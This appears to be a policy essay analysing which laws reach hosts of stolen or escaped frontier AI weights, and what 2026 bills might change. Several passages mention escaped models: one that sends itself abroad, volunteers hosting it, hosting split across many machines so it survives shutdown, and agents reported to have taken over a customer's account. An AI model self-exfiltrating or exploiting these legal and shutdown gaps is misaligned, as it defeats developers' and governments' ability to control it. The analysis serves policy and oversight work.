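The United States briefly planned to require an export license for sending frontier weights to almost any country. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *AI Diffusion Rule*. It added ECCN 4E091 to the list of controlled items, covering the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except models whose developers had published the weights and closed models weaker than the best open ones. The *AI Diffusion Rule* also extended the control to some weights produced abroad. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster*,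 the rule presumed that some cloud services would lead to an illegal export of a controlled model.

Under that rule, a thief who copied frontier weights to a server in Brazil would have made an illegal export. A Brazilian host that knew this would have broken General Prohibition Ten by keeping the weights. But companies didn't have to comply until 15 May 2025, and BIS announced two days earlier that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

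No entry on the list now names model weights. They are probably still subject to the EAR. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself", and *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review) says that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. But items subject to the EAR that aren't on the list generally need a licence only for embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and certain military or weapons uses. A thief who sends the weights to an ordinary company in France therefore probably doesn't violate the EAR, and neither does the company by hosting them. If the thief sends them to Iran or to a Chinese military intelligence agency, a host that knows this can't lawfully store them. A version retrained specifically for hacking might also fall under older controls on intrusion software.

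Two further arguments could help a host. First, the EAR don't apply to software and technology that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. A file-sharing link might make the weights public in that sense, though it would be odd if a thief could end the government's control by publishing them. Second, if a model sent itself abroad, there may be no exporter and so no violation, though a helper who opened the connection from another country would come closest to being an exporter.

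### The letter to Anthropic

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In a letter dated 30 June, the department told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News (2026).

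A letter like this may not bind a thief, because the regulations let BIS impose the requirement by informing a person, and BIS informed Anthropic. If hackers had copied Mythos 5 to Singapore that month, a host there could have argued that nobody had violated the letter. Once BIS identified the host, it could send the host a letter too.

The letter also treated remote access to a model as an export, so a reseller with foreign subscribers may need licences even though the weights never leave its servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this contradicted three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies had relied on for years. Harvard Law Review compares model access to object code. A company can release object code to a foreign employee in the United States without a deemed export, even though the employee might,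 with effort, work out the source code from it. By that logic, the possibility of distilling a model from its answers shouldn't make the answers an export.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access, and that seems the better view. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter in June, but the letter's withdrawal may have made the case moot.

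Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put powerful models into ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items it hasn't yet added to the main list. If that entry covered the models' weights, General Prohibition Ten could again apply to foreign hosts of stolen copies.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The rule that removed the control on model weights also added a control on chips, section 744.24. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

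"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The sixteen H100s that might run a stolen frontier model are about 2% of that.

The rule therefore regulates the use of chips, whether or not the model run on them is stolen. A Malaysian data centre that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company needs a licence even if the company uses them to train its own model, unless they are for a commercial recommender system such as an online shop's. If the same company rents only sixteen to run a stolen model, section 744.24 doesn't apply. BIS listed "algorithmic theft" among the threats it had in mind, but it meant theft that Chinese companies might use the computing power to commit.

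The rule could still expose some hosts of stolen models to liability. Data centres have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, so they will find it harder to claim they didn't know whom they were serving. A centre that has already received its chips also needs a licence if it starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

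Prosecutors may also find it easier to prove that the chips are illegal than that the weights are. If a host in China runs a stolen model on smuggled H100s, General Prohibition Ten covers its use of the chips even if no rule controls the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after weights are public if they apply at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint, at least for models too large to run on a gaming computer.

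### Sanctions on foreign hosts

The US government can impose sanctions without a trial or an arrest. Executive Order 13694, signed by President Obama in 2015, lets the Treasury sanction people who steal trade secrets by hacking. It also covers anyone outside the United States who receives or uses such secrets for commercial gain, knowing they were stolen. The theft must pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. A foreign reseller of stolen frontier weights would fit this description closely.

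The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) covers foreigners who knowingly carry out or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. It also covers those who give the theft significant support, including goods and services, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved. The theft must also pose a significant threat, and Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-of-Its-Kind Sanctions* notes that it's uncertain how officials will interpret that requirement. Theft of frontier weights should easily qualify, but it would probably be harder to apply the Act to a cloud company that was slow to answer one letter.

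The State Department first used PAIPA on 24 February 2026, against a Russian broker called Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Operation Zero bought and resold exploits, or techniques for breaking into software. Peter Williams, an Australian, had stolen eight exploits from his employer, an American defence contractor, between 2022 and 2025, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The Treasury sanctioned the network the same day under the 2015 order, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. The case would have looked much the same if the eight exploits had been model weights.

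Hosting companies can be sanctioned too. In July 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a bulletproof host in St Petersburg that had rented servers to ransomware gangs and to criminals who steal passwords. The listing blocked any Aeza property in the United States or held by Americans, who must report it to the Treasury. It also barred Americans from doing business with the company, including selling it network connections, software or chips. The listing didn't shut down any machines in Russia, but foreign banks often refuse listed customers because they could face sanctions themselves.

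Aeza tried to evade sanctions by moving its network to other companies. In November 2025 the Treasury sanctioned one of them, a British firm called Hypercore, as a front for Aeza. Sanctions therefore make hosting more expensive, but officials have to keep tracking the host as it changes its name. The Treasury has also sanctioned other suppliers, such as First VPN Service, which sold ransomware groups a way to hide their internet connections, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*.

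An American cloud company can owe civil penalties for serving a sanctioned customer even if it did not know who the customer was. If the Treasury adds the reseller to its sanctions list, every American company that rents chips to it has to stop, and none can defend itself by arguing that it offers the same service to everyone.

### American trade secret law abroad

Under section 1837 of Title 18, the Economic Espionage Act applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. The Act therefore covers an American who runs stolen weights in Lisbon. Whether it covers a foreign host depends on what counts as such an act.

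A federal appeals court read section 1837 broadly in *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024). Hytera, a Chinese company, had hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential files with them. Hytera used the files to make two-way radios that were practically identical to Motorola's, and sold them around the world. The court held that section 1837 also applies to private suits under the DTSA, and that Hytera's promotion of the radios at American trade shows was enough to let Motorola claim Hytera's profits from sales in every country. It upheld about $407 million in DTSA damages.

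A foreign reseller that advertises to Americans or sells them subscriptions is in much the same position as Hytera, and could owe the developer its profits from customers everywhere. If a foreign cloud company has no American business, the developer could still argue that the hacker's break-in counts as the required act in the United States, because the statute doesn't say who must commit the act. But the break-in furthered the hacker's offence, and it's a stretch to say that it furthered a stranger's later decision to keep the files. The argument is stronger if the host agreed to take the weights before the break-in.

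### Getting hold of a foreign host

Even if the statute applies, the developer first has to deliver the court papers to the host. In most countries, a government office passes them on under the Hague Service Convention. In China that can take a year or more. Russia has refused American requests to serve papers in civil cases since 2003, so American judges sometimes allow service by email instead.

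Evidence is harder to get when the host is in another country. China's Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. Police can ask for help under treaties, but a request may take months, and by then the host may have overwritten its logs. American cloud companies are an exception, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires them to hand over data they control in response to a valid warrant, even if the data is stored abroad.

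Neither Russia nor China has an extradition treaty with the United States, and both refuse to extradite their own citizens. Germany doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States either. Suspects can still be arrested when they travel abroad. In 2012, Romanian police arrested Mihai Paunescu, who rented servers to criminals, but he avoided extradition until the Colombian authorities detained him at Bogotá airport in 2021.

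A developer that wins damages in court still has to collect them. Hytera's American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy three months after the 2020 jury verdict for Motorola. English courts can enforce a foreign award of money, but a 1980 statute bars them from enforcing a judgment that multiplies the claimant's loss. Treble damages under California law would be unenforceable there, and a DTSA award increased for malice might be too. English courts also don't generally enforce foreign injunctions, so a developer that wants a server in London switched off will usually have to sue there.

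### Trade secret law in Europe, Britain and China

| | What makes a recipient liable | Relief for a user who acted in good faith |
|---|---|---|
| United States (DTSA) | Acquiring, disclosing or using the secret when it knew or had reason to know | In exceptional circumstances, a court can allow use for a royalty |
| EU | Acquiring, using or disclosing the secret when it knew or ought to have known | A court can order compensation instead of an injunction |
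| England | Taking, using or disclosing information that it knew, or had notice, was confidential | The same option as in the EU |
| China | Obtaining, disclosing or using the secret, or letting others use it, when it knew or should have known | A good-faith buyer of a technical secret may be able to keep using it for a reasonable fee |

Under Article 4(3) of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, a person who took a secret unlawfully or is breaking a duty of confidence may not use or disclose it. Article 4(4) extends liability to anyone who got the secret from such a person, directly or through others, and "ought, under the circumstances, to have known" that. This may require more inquiry than the American test of having reason to know. Article 4(5), on goods that benefit from a stolen secret, covers storage only when the goods are meant for sale, so it hardly fits a cloud company storing a customer's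 files.

EU law provides a special injunction against intermediaries for copyright and other intellectual property rights, but the directive does not. A cloud company in Frankfurt that ignores a convincing letter about stolen weights may lose its hosting exemption but still win the case if the court decides that only its customer uses the weights.

Under Article 13(3), a court can let someone who innocently bought a stolen secret, and later learned of the theft, pay compensation instead of having to stop using it. The buyer must have had no reason to suspect the theft when they used the secret, an injunction must be disproportionately harmful to them, and money must be reasonably satisfactory for the owner. The compensation can't exceed what a licence would have cost for the period in which the court could have banned the use. Suppose a hospital in Lyon innocently built a diagnostic system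 on stolen weights, a licence would have cost €300,000 a year, and the weights would have stayed secret for two more years. The hospital would pay at most €600,000 to keep its system. A reseller that bought from a suspicious broker would not qualify, because it had reason to suspect the theft.

Britain copied most of these rules in 2018 and kept them after leaving the EU, alongside its older law on breach of confidence. English courts also hear some claims against foreign defendants. In *Celgard v. Senior* (2020), an American maker of battery parts accused a Chinese rival of using its trade secrets, which a former employee had allegedly taken to China. The Court of Appeal let the case proceed in England because the rival was sending its products to a British customer. A foreign reseller with British subscribers might face the same argument, though it supplies a model's outputs rather than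 goods.

Britain's harshest rule is in the National Security Act 2023, under which a person who obtains, copies or retains a trade secret without authority can get 14 years in prison if they act for a foreign power or to benefit one. The offence applies even if they didn't know they lacked authority, as long as they ought to have known. Because it covers retaining a secret, it could apply to a host that received the weights innocently but kept them for a foreign intelligence service after learning it had no authority to hold them. British hacking law probably doesn't cover running stolen weights on one's own machine.

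On paper, Chinese law is the strictest of the four for a cloud company. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, last revised in 2025, lists electronic intrusion as an improper way to get a trade secret. It also holds a third party liable for allowing others to use a secret that it knows or should know was stolen. That fairly describes a cloud company that rents chips to the thief after a warning. Once the owner produces initial evidence, the law can shift the burden of proof to the defendant. Courts can multiply damages by up to five in malicious and serious cases.

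Chinese courts have used these powers. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court ordered the electric car maker WM Motor to pay its rival Geely about 640 million yuan (nearly $90 million) after dozens of Geely's staff had moved to WM and taken technical secrets with them. Both companies were Chinese, but an American AI developer would have to disclose enough about its model to a Chinese court to prove the theft, and it would be unlikely to win if the host was working for the Chinese state.

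## Hosts that existing law fails to deter, and proposals to reach them

The table shows how the main American laws would treat the seven hosts. It assumes that the weights are still secret and that both the repository and the notified cloud have received a well-supported letter. It omits export controls and sanctions, which depend more on the countries involved than on the type of host.

| Host | Trade secret suit | Trade secret crime | Hacking | Helping a wrongdoer | Negligence towards outsiders |
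|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware cloud | No: no reason to know | No: no knowledge | No: own machines | No: no knowledge | No: probably no duty to screen customers |
| Notified cloud | Doubtful: renting out chips may not be use | Doubtful: it may intend only to collect rent | No: own machines | Doubtful: same service as for everyone | Likely for physical harm it had warning of |
| Model repository | Doubtful: Section 230 may block the claim | Doubtful: it may not intend anyone to profit | No: own machines | Doubtful: open to everyone | Doubtful: Section 230 again |
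| Reseller | Likely: it bought and uses the weights | Likely if it knew of the theft | No, unless it ordered the break-in | Doubtful: one purchase isn't a conspiracy | Likely: it chose to run the model |
| Home user | Likely if there was reason to know | Doubtful: little economic benefit | No: own machine | No: acts alone | Doubtful: depends on how they use it |
| Willing helper | Doubtful: storage may not be use | Doubtful: perhaps no profit motive and no thief | Doubtful: depends on intending break-ins | No: a model isn't an offender | Likely: it knew what it was keeping |
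| Hijacked firm | No: it didn't seek the weights | No: no intent | No: it is the victim | No: no intent | Doubtful: only if its security was careless |

Few people would want to punish a cloud provider that does not know it is hosting the weights, or a firm whose computers were hijacked to host them. Cloud providers that have been notified, repository operators and willing helpers are more troubling, because they can know exactly what they are hosting and still have a good chance of avoiding liability to the developer.

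### What a penalty has to outweigh

A penalty deters a host if its expected cost is greater than the host's expected gain. The expected cost is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a reseller would make $2 million from a stolen model, and there is a 5% chance that somebody catches it and wins in court. The penalty would have to be more than $40 million to deter the reseller, because 5% of $40 million is $2 million.

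Civil damages would usually be much too low to deter the reseller. Under the DTSA, a court could take the reseller's $2 million profit and, if the reseller acted maliciously, add as much as twice that amount, for a total of up to $6 million. With a 5% chance of paying the full $6 million, the reseller's expected cost is $300,000, which would leave an average profit of $1.7 million unless the developer could prove large losses of its own.

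The maximum criminal fine for a company is high enough to deter hosts that could pay it. For a model that would cost $200 million to train, the maximum is $600 million, which gives an expected cost of $30 million. But a reseller with a few million dollars can't pay $600 million, and its owners lose little more from a fine of that size than from one just large enough to bankrupt the company.

Owners can't avoid prison through bankruptcy, but some people would accept a 5% chance of prison for $2 million. Linwei Ding's sentence was one day less than a year, and a 5% chance of that sentence averages out to 18 days in prison. Even a 5% chance of the ten-year maximum averages out to only six months.

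Raising the chance of detection is more promising. If it were 50%, any penalty above $4 million would be enough to deter a host, and the DTSA already allows $6 million. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity.

A much smaller penalty would deter a cloud company that has received a letter. The company earns only about $23,000 a month from renting out sixteen H100s, and the letter makes it easy to prove what the company knew. If it had a 50% chance of paying a penalty for each month's delay, a penalty above $46,000 a month would outweigh the rent. At present, it may owe the developer nothing. Many large cloud companies would probably act on a convincing letter anyway to protect their reputations.

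### Why some hosts have little to fear

No general American law requires a host to look for stolen weights, report them or shut them down. Congress does require online services to report child sexual abuse images they know about, though not to search for them. A large service that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation.

Trade secret claims belong to the developer, which may prefer not to sue because a lawsuit would reveal to customers, investors and regulators that its security had failed. The people a stolen model might later harm have no claim until it harms them, and they may never learn the model exists. Prosecutors can act without the developer's agreement, but they usually need its help to prove what the host has.

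Section 1832 may not cover a volunteer who hosts an escaped model out of sympathy. Trade secret law also offers little once the weights are widely available, because it protects the commercial value of secrecy, although a model that can help people build weapons is just as dangerous after it becomes public.

Small hosts are also hard to sue in large numbers. Between 2003 and 2008, American record companies sued roughly 35,000 people for sharing music, but the practice continued. Several hosts could also run one model together. With Petals, software that AI researchers released in 2022, volunteers each hold a few layers of a large model and pass the intermediate results to one another over the internet. Someone holding one-fiftieth of a stolen model could argue that the fragment has no value by itself, and switching off that person's computer would not stop the model if another volunteer held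 the same layers.

Hosts in Russia or China have less to fear from American courts than from sanctions. The proposals below would do little to change that, except by making it harder for foreigners to rent American machines.

### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run identification programmes for foreign customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Banks already run similar programmes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal covers services on which customers can run software that isn't predefined. Renting out chips to run a stolen model would clearly qualify.

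Cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in hacking, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. A company that was wilfully blind to such a transaction would be treated as knowing about it. But the duty concerns training, so a foreigner who only ran a finished model would not trigger it.

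The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have adopted the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed it as proposed in a version based on a March 2025 copy. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule in January 2025. The other, which he signed in 2021, is the basis for the identification requirements.

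Identification could deter theft by raising the chance of detection. If it raised the reseller's chance of punishment from 5% to 20%, the penalty needed to outweigh a $2 million gain would fall from $40 million to $10 million. The developer would also know whom to sue. But identification would not affect home users, who own their chips, and would do little about an escaped model that takes over an honest customer's account, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

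The main objection to the proposed know-your-customer rules is the burden on cloud companies. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists audits, government approval of each company's programme, and warnings about suspicious customers, all backed by civil and criminal penalties. Large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. Collecting identity documents also creates a new target for hackers.

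A size threshold would spare many customers, but it is hard to set one for stolen models. Sixteen H100s might be enough to run a frontier model, and plenty of ordinary start-ups rent that many. The November 2026 export rule applies to about 760 H100s or more, so a threshold designed to catch large training projects could easily miss someone running a stolen model.

### California's computing cluster clauses

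California's SB 1047 had the same weakness. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Besides its better-known rules on developers, it covered operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit calculations.

An operator would have had to identify a customer who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, ask about the customer's business purpose, and record the internet addresses used to reach the machines. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. The inclusion of operation matters because a developer that finds a stolen copy of its model needs the host to be able to stop it from running.

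But the customer running that copy wouldn't normally have triggered these duties. A covered model was generally one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Sixteen H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need almost 200 years to reach 10²⁶. The bill also required operators to be able to shut customers down, but it didn't require them to do so whenever a developer reported a theft.

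Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, observed that after the veto, several states put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability. Its three main examples were bills in California, New York and Michigan that would make large developers publish their safety and security plans. Such plans might prevent some thefts, but they don't require hosts to do anything after a theft.

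### A duty to stop on official notice

A law could instead require any host to shut down a model when a government agency orders it to. Under a 2021 EU regulation, companies that host terrorist content must remove it within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. A similar rule for stolen weights would work well for a cloud company that has been notified of a theft, because the company would no longer have to judge the developer's evidence or decide whether renting out chips counts as using a trade secret. The developer could also show the model's fingerprints and licence records to the agency without revealing them to the host or the suspected thief.

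One bill in Congress comes close to reaching these hosts. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit its AI model in an emergency, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A cloud company earns $768 a day from renting out sixteen H100s, so even a tiny chance of the maximum penalty would outweigh the rent.

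The bill would also require covered companies to build a "kill switch" into their most powerful models or face penalties of up to $2 million a day. The switch would stop a stolen copy only if it still worked on someone else's machine, where a thief could try to remove it. The shutdown order is more useful, but it might apply only to a company's own model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the department, would decide which companies and models the law covers. CISA might be able to include cloud companies, though the bill's supporters have mostly talked about developers.

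An official could misuse this power or make a mistake. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was aimed at foreigners but cut off everyone. A fair law would make an emergency order expire within days unless a judge confirmed it, and would compensate an honest customer for a wrongful shutdown. It should also protect a cloud company that obeys the order from breach-of-contract claims.

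### Reporting thefts and rewarding informants

An agency can't order a shutdown if nobody tells it about the theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal discussion draft from June 2026 dropped the requirement of actual harm. That change seems wise because a report is most useful before anyone is hurt.

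The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 also treats stolen weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents, according to the bill-tracking website PolicyRisk. Mandatory reporting would make developers tell at least the government about incidents they would rather keep quiet, but it wouldn't cover a host that finds the model first. Congress could require hosts to report what they know without requiring them to search, as it does for child abuse images. Since federal law limits what cloud companies may voluntarily tell the government about customers' files, the new law would need to clearly permit these reports.

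A hijacked firm may also be afraid to report an escaped model, because the report could give anyone the model attacked evidence of the firm's poor security. Barring claimants from using the report itself as evidence would reduce that fear, while still letting them prove carelessness in other ways.

Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills and a government hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, worried employees at an AI company could have warned the government but didn't know whom to contact. Staff at a cloud company or a reseller could have the same problem.

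Paying informants could give them a stronger reason to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. BSA, a software industry trade association, has advertised rewards of up to $1 million for reports of businesses using unlicensed programs. The June 2026 draft includes protections for whistleblowers (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*), but protection from dismissal is a weaker incentive than a share of the fine.

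Suppose the reseller has ten employees who know about the theft, and a reward gives each an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. If every report led to punishment, a penalty of just over $5 million would deter the reseller, so the DTSA's $6 million would be enough. In practice, some reports would not lead to punishment, and the reseller might tell fewer people.

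Rewards also attract false accusations, and an informant may delay reporting until the profits grow. If the reseller has no money left, somebody else has to fund the reward. Rewards don't help catch a home user who tells nobody about the model, because no one else knows there is anything to report.

### An offence of running a stolen or escaped model

Congress could make it a crime to run a closed frontier model while knowing that its weights left the developer's control without permission. If the offence applied whether or not a person had removed the weights, a willing helper couldn't argue that nobody stole them. The offence would cover volunteers if it didn't require a profit motive, and people who knowingly use a leaked model after it becomes public if it didn't require the weights to be secret. Courts also wouldn't have to decide whether a host "uses" a trade secret.

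No major bill seems to go this far. The nearest is one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A reseller that runs agents for subscribers could be an operator, and so could a helper who sets an escaped model to work. A cloud company would again say that only its customer operates the agent. The bill also wouldn't punish anyone for keeping a model that never hacks anybody.

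The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether existing American law covers rogue agents. The doubts about whether trade secret and hacking law reach hosts support their view. The threat of a lawsuit can't deter a notified cloud company that expects to win.

A new offence would need exceptions for the hijacked firm, which has to be able to isolate a copy and call the police, and for investigators, who may need to run the model to learn what it can do. The offence should probably also require actual knowledge or wilful blindness, because someone who downloads a merged model from a public website often can't tell what is in it.

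Even then, the offence would do little to deter most home users. Only a penalty above $2.4 million would deter someone who saves $240 a year on a subscription and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of punishment. No court should fine a hobbyist that much, so the law would have to rely on removing public links and on people's general willingness to obey it.

### What the 2026 bills would do about hosts

The three most ambitious bills before Congress mainly target developers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, so California could revive its cluster clauses even if one of the bills passed.

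The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later substantial modification (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A reseller that heavily retrained stolen weights might therefore become a frontier developer, but one that ran an unchanged copy would not. The heavier duties depend on how much a company spends on AI development, and a reseller of stolen weights has avoided most of that spending. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors described the bill as "focusing only on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

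Under the July version, the maximum penalty for disobeying an emergency order is also high, at $10 million per violation per day, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, according to PolicyRisk. These penalties would easily deter a cloud company if such an order could bind it. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version contains no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A thief won't apply for approval, but the rule might help against resellers if it forbids anyone from offering an unapproved model, though much less if it applies only to developers. Offering a stolen model would not violate the rule if the government had approved the model before the theft.

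The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. It could best reach hosts through an emergency power to stop dangerous models, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes as a response to "serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that this power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. The bill's sponsors are still asking for comments, so they could state explicitly that an order may go to whoever is running the model.

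| Proposal | Latest known step | Hosts it might reach |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July version sent to House committees; since revised | A reseller that heavily retrains the model |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate on 3 December 2026 | Perhaps a reseller offering an unapproved model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Any host, if emergency orders can bind companies other than developers |
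| Lieu–Moran kill switch bill | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 | Cloud companies, if CISA includes them |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced in the Senate by 1 October 2026 | A reseller, home user or helper whose agent hacks someone |

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits Congress's power to stop people from publishing information, even information that someone else obtained illegally. The leading case is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). During a Pennsylvania teachers' pay dispute, an unknown person recorded a mobile phone call between Gloria Bartnicki, the union's negotiator, and the union's president, who talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. Frederick Vopper, a radio host, later played the tape on air. A federal law forbade anyone to disclose a call they had reason to know was illegally intercepted.

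The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Vopper. He had played no part in the interception, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call concerned a public issue. The majority thought the government should normally deter illegal interception by punishing the person who does it, not by silencing someone who later receives the information. A repository could use the same argument against a law that punishes it for hosting weights that a hacker stole.

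But the Court expressly left open whether the government could forbid the disclosure of trade secrets. Reading the weights themselves also reveals little about any public issue. A journalist who publishes a stolen memo about a model's dangers has a much stronger claim under *Bartnicki* than a website that offers the complete model for download. A reseller who runs the model on private servers isn't publishing the weights.

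Whether weights count as speech is a separate dispute. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers also share and study weights, but people can't read billions of numbers the way they read a program. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any system for licensing weights should still include First Amendment protections.

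Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated DeCSS, the DVD-unscrambling program from *Bunner*, as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted the program's function and not any ideas it expressed. A ban on running a stolen model would be easier to defend on this ground than a ban on distributing one. For removal orders, Congress could adopt the safeguards that the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which included a quick decision by a judge and a burden of proof on the censor.

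### Privacy and lawful open models

Requiring cloud companies to scan every customer's files would find more stolen models than any of these proposals, but it would have the most serious drawbacks. The scans would cover medical records and trade secrets that businesses keep in the cloud. Courts might treat scans required by law as government searches, which normally require a warrant under the Fourth Amendment. An effective scanning law would probably also have to restrict confidential computing. Orders about named accounts avoid most of these problems.

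Heavy penalties could also harm people who share models lawfully. A repository earns almost nothing from any one hobbyist's upload, so if keeping a stolen model might cost it millions, it has a strong incentive to delete anything that resembles one, including lawful models built on the same published weights. A new law could reduce that risk by covering only models whose developers have never published them, penalising a repository only after an official notice, and making the agency restore a model quickly if the match is wrong.
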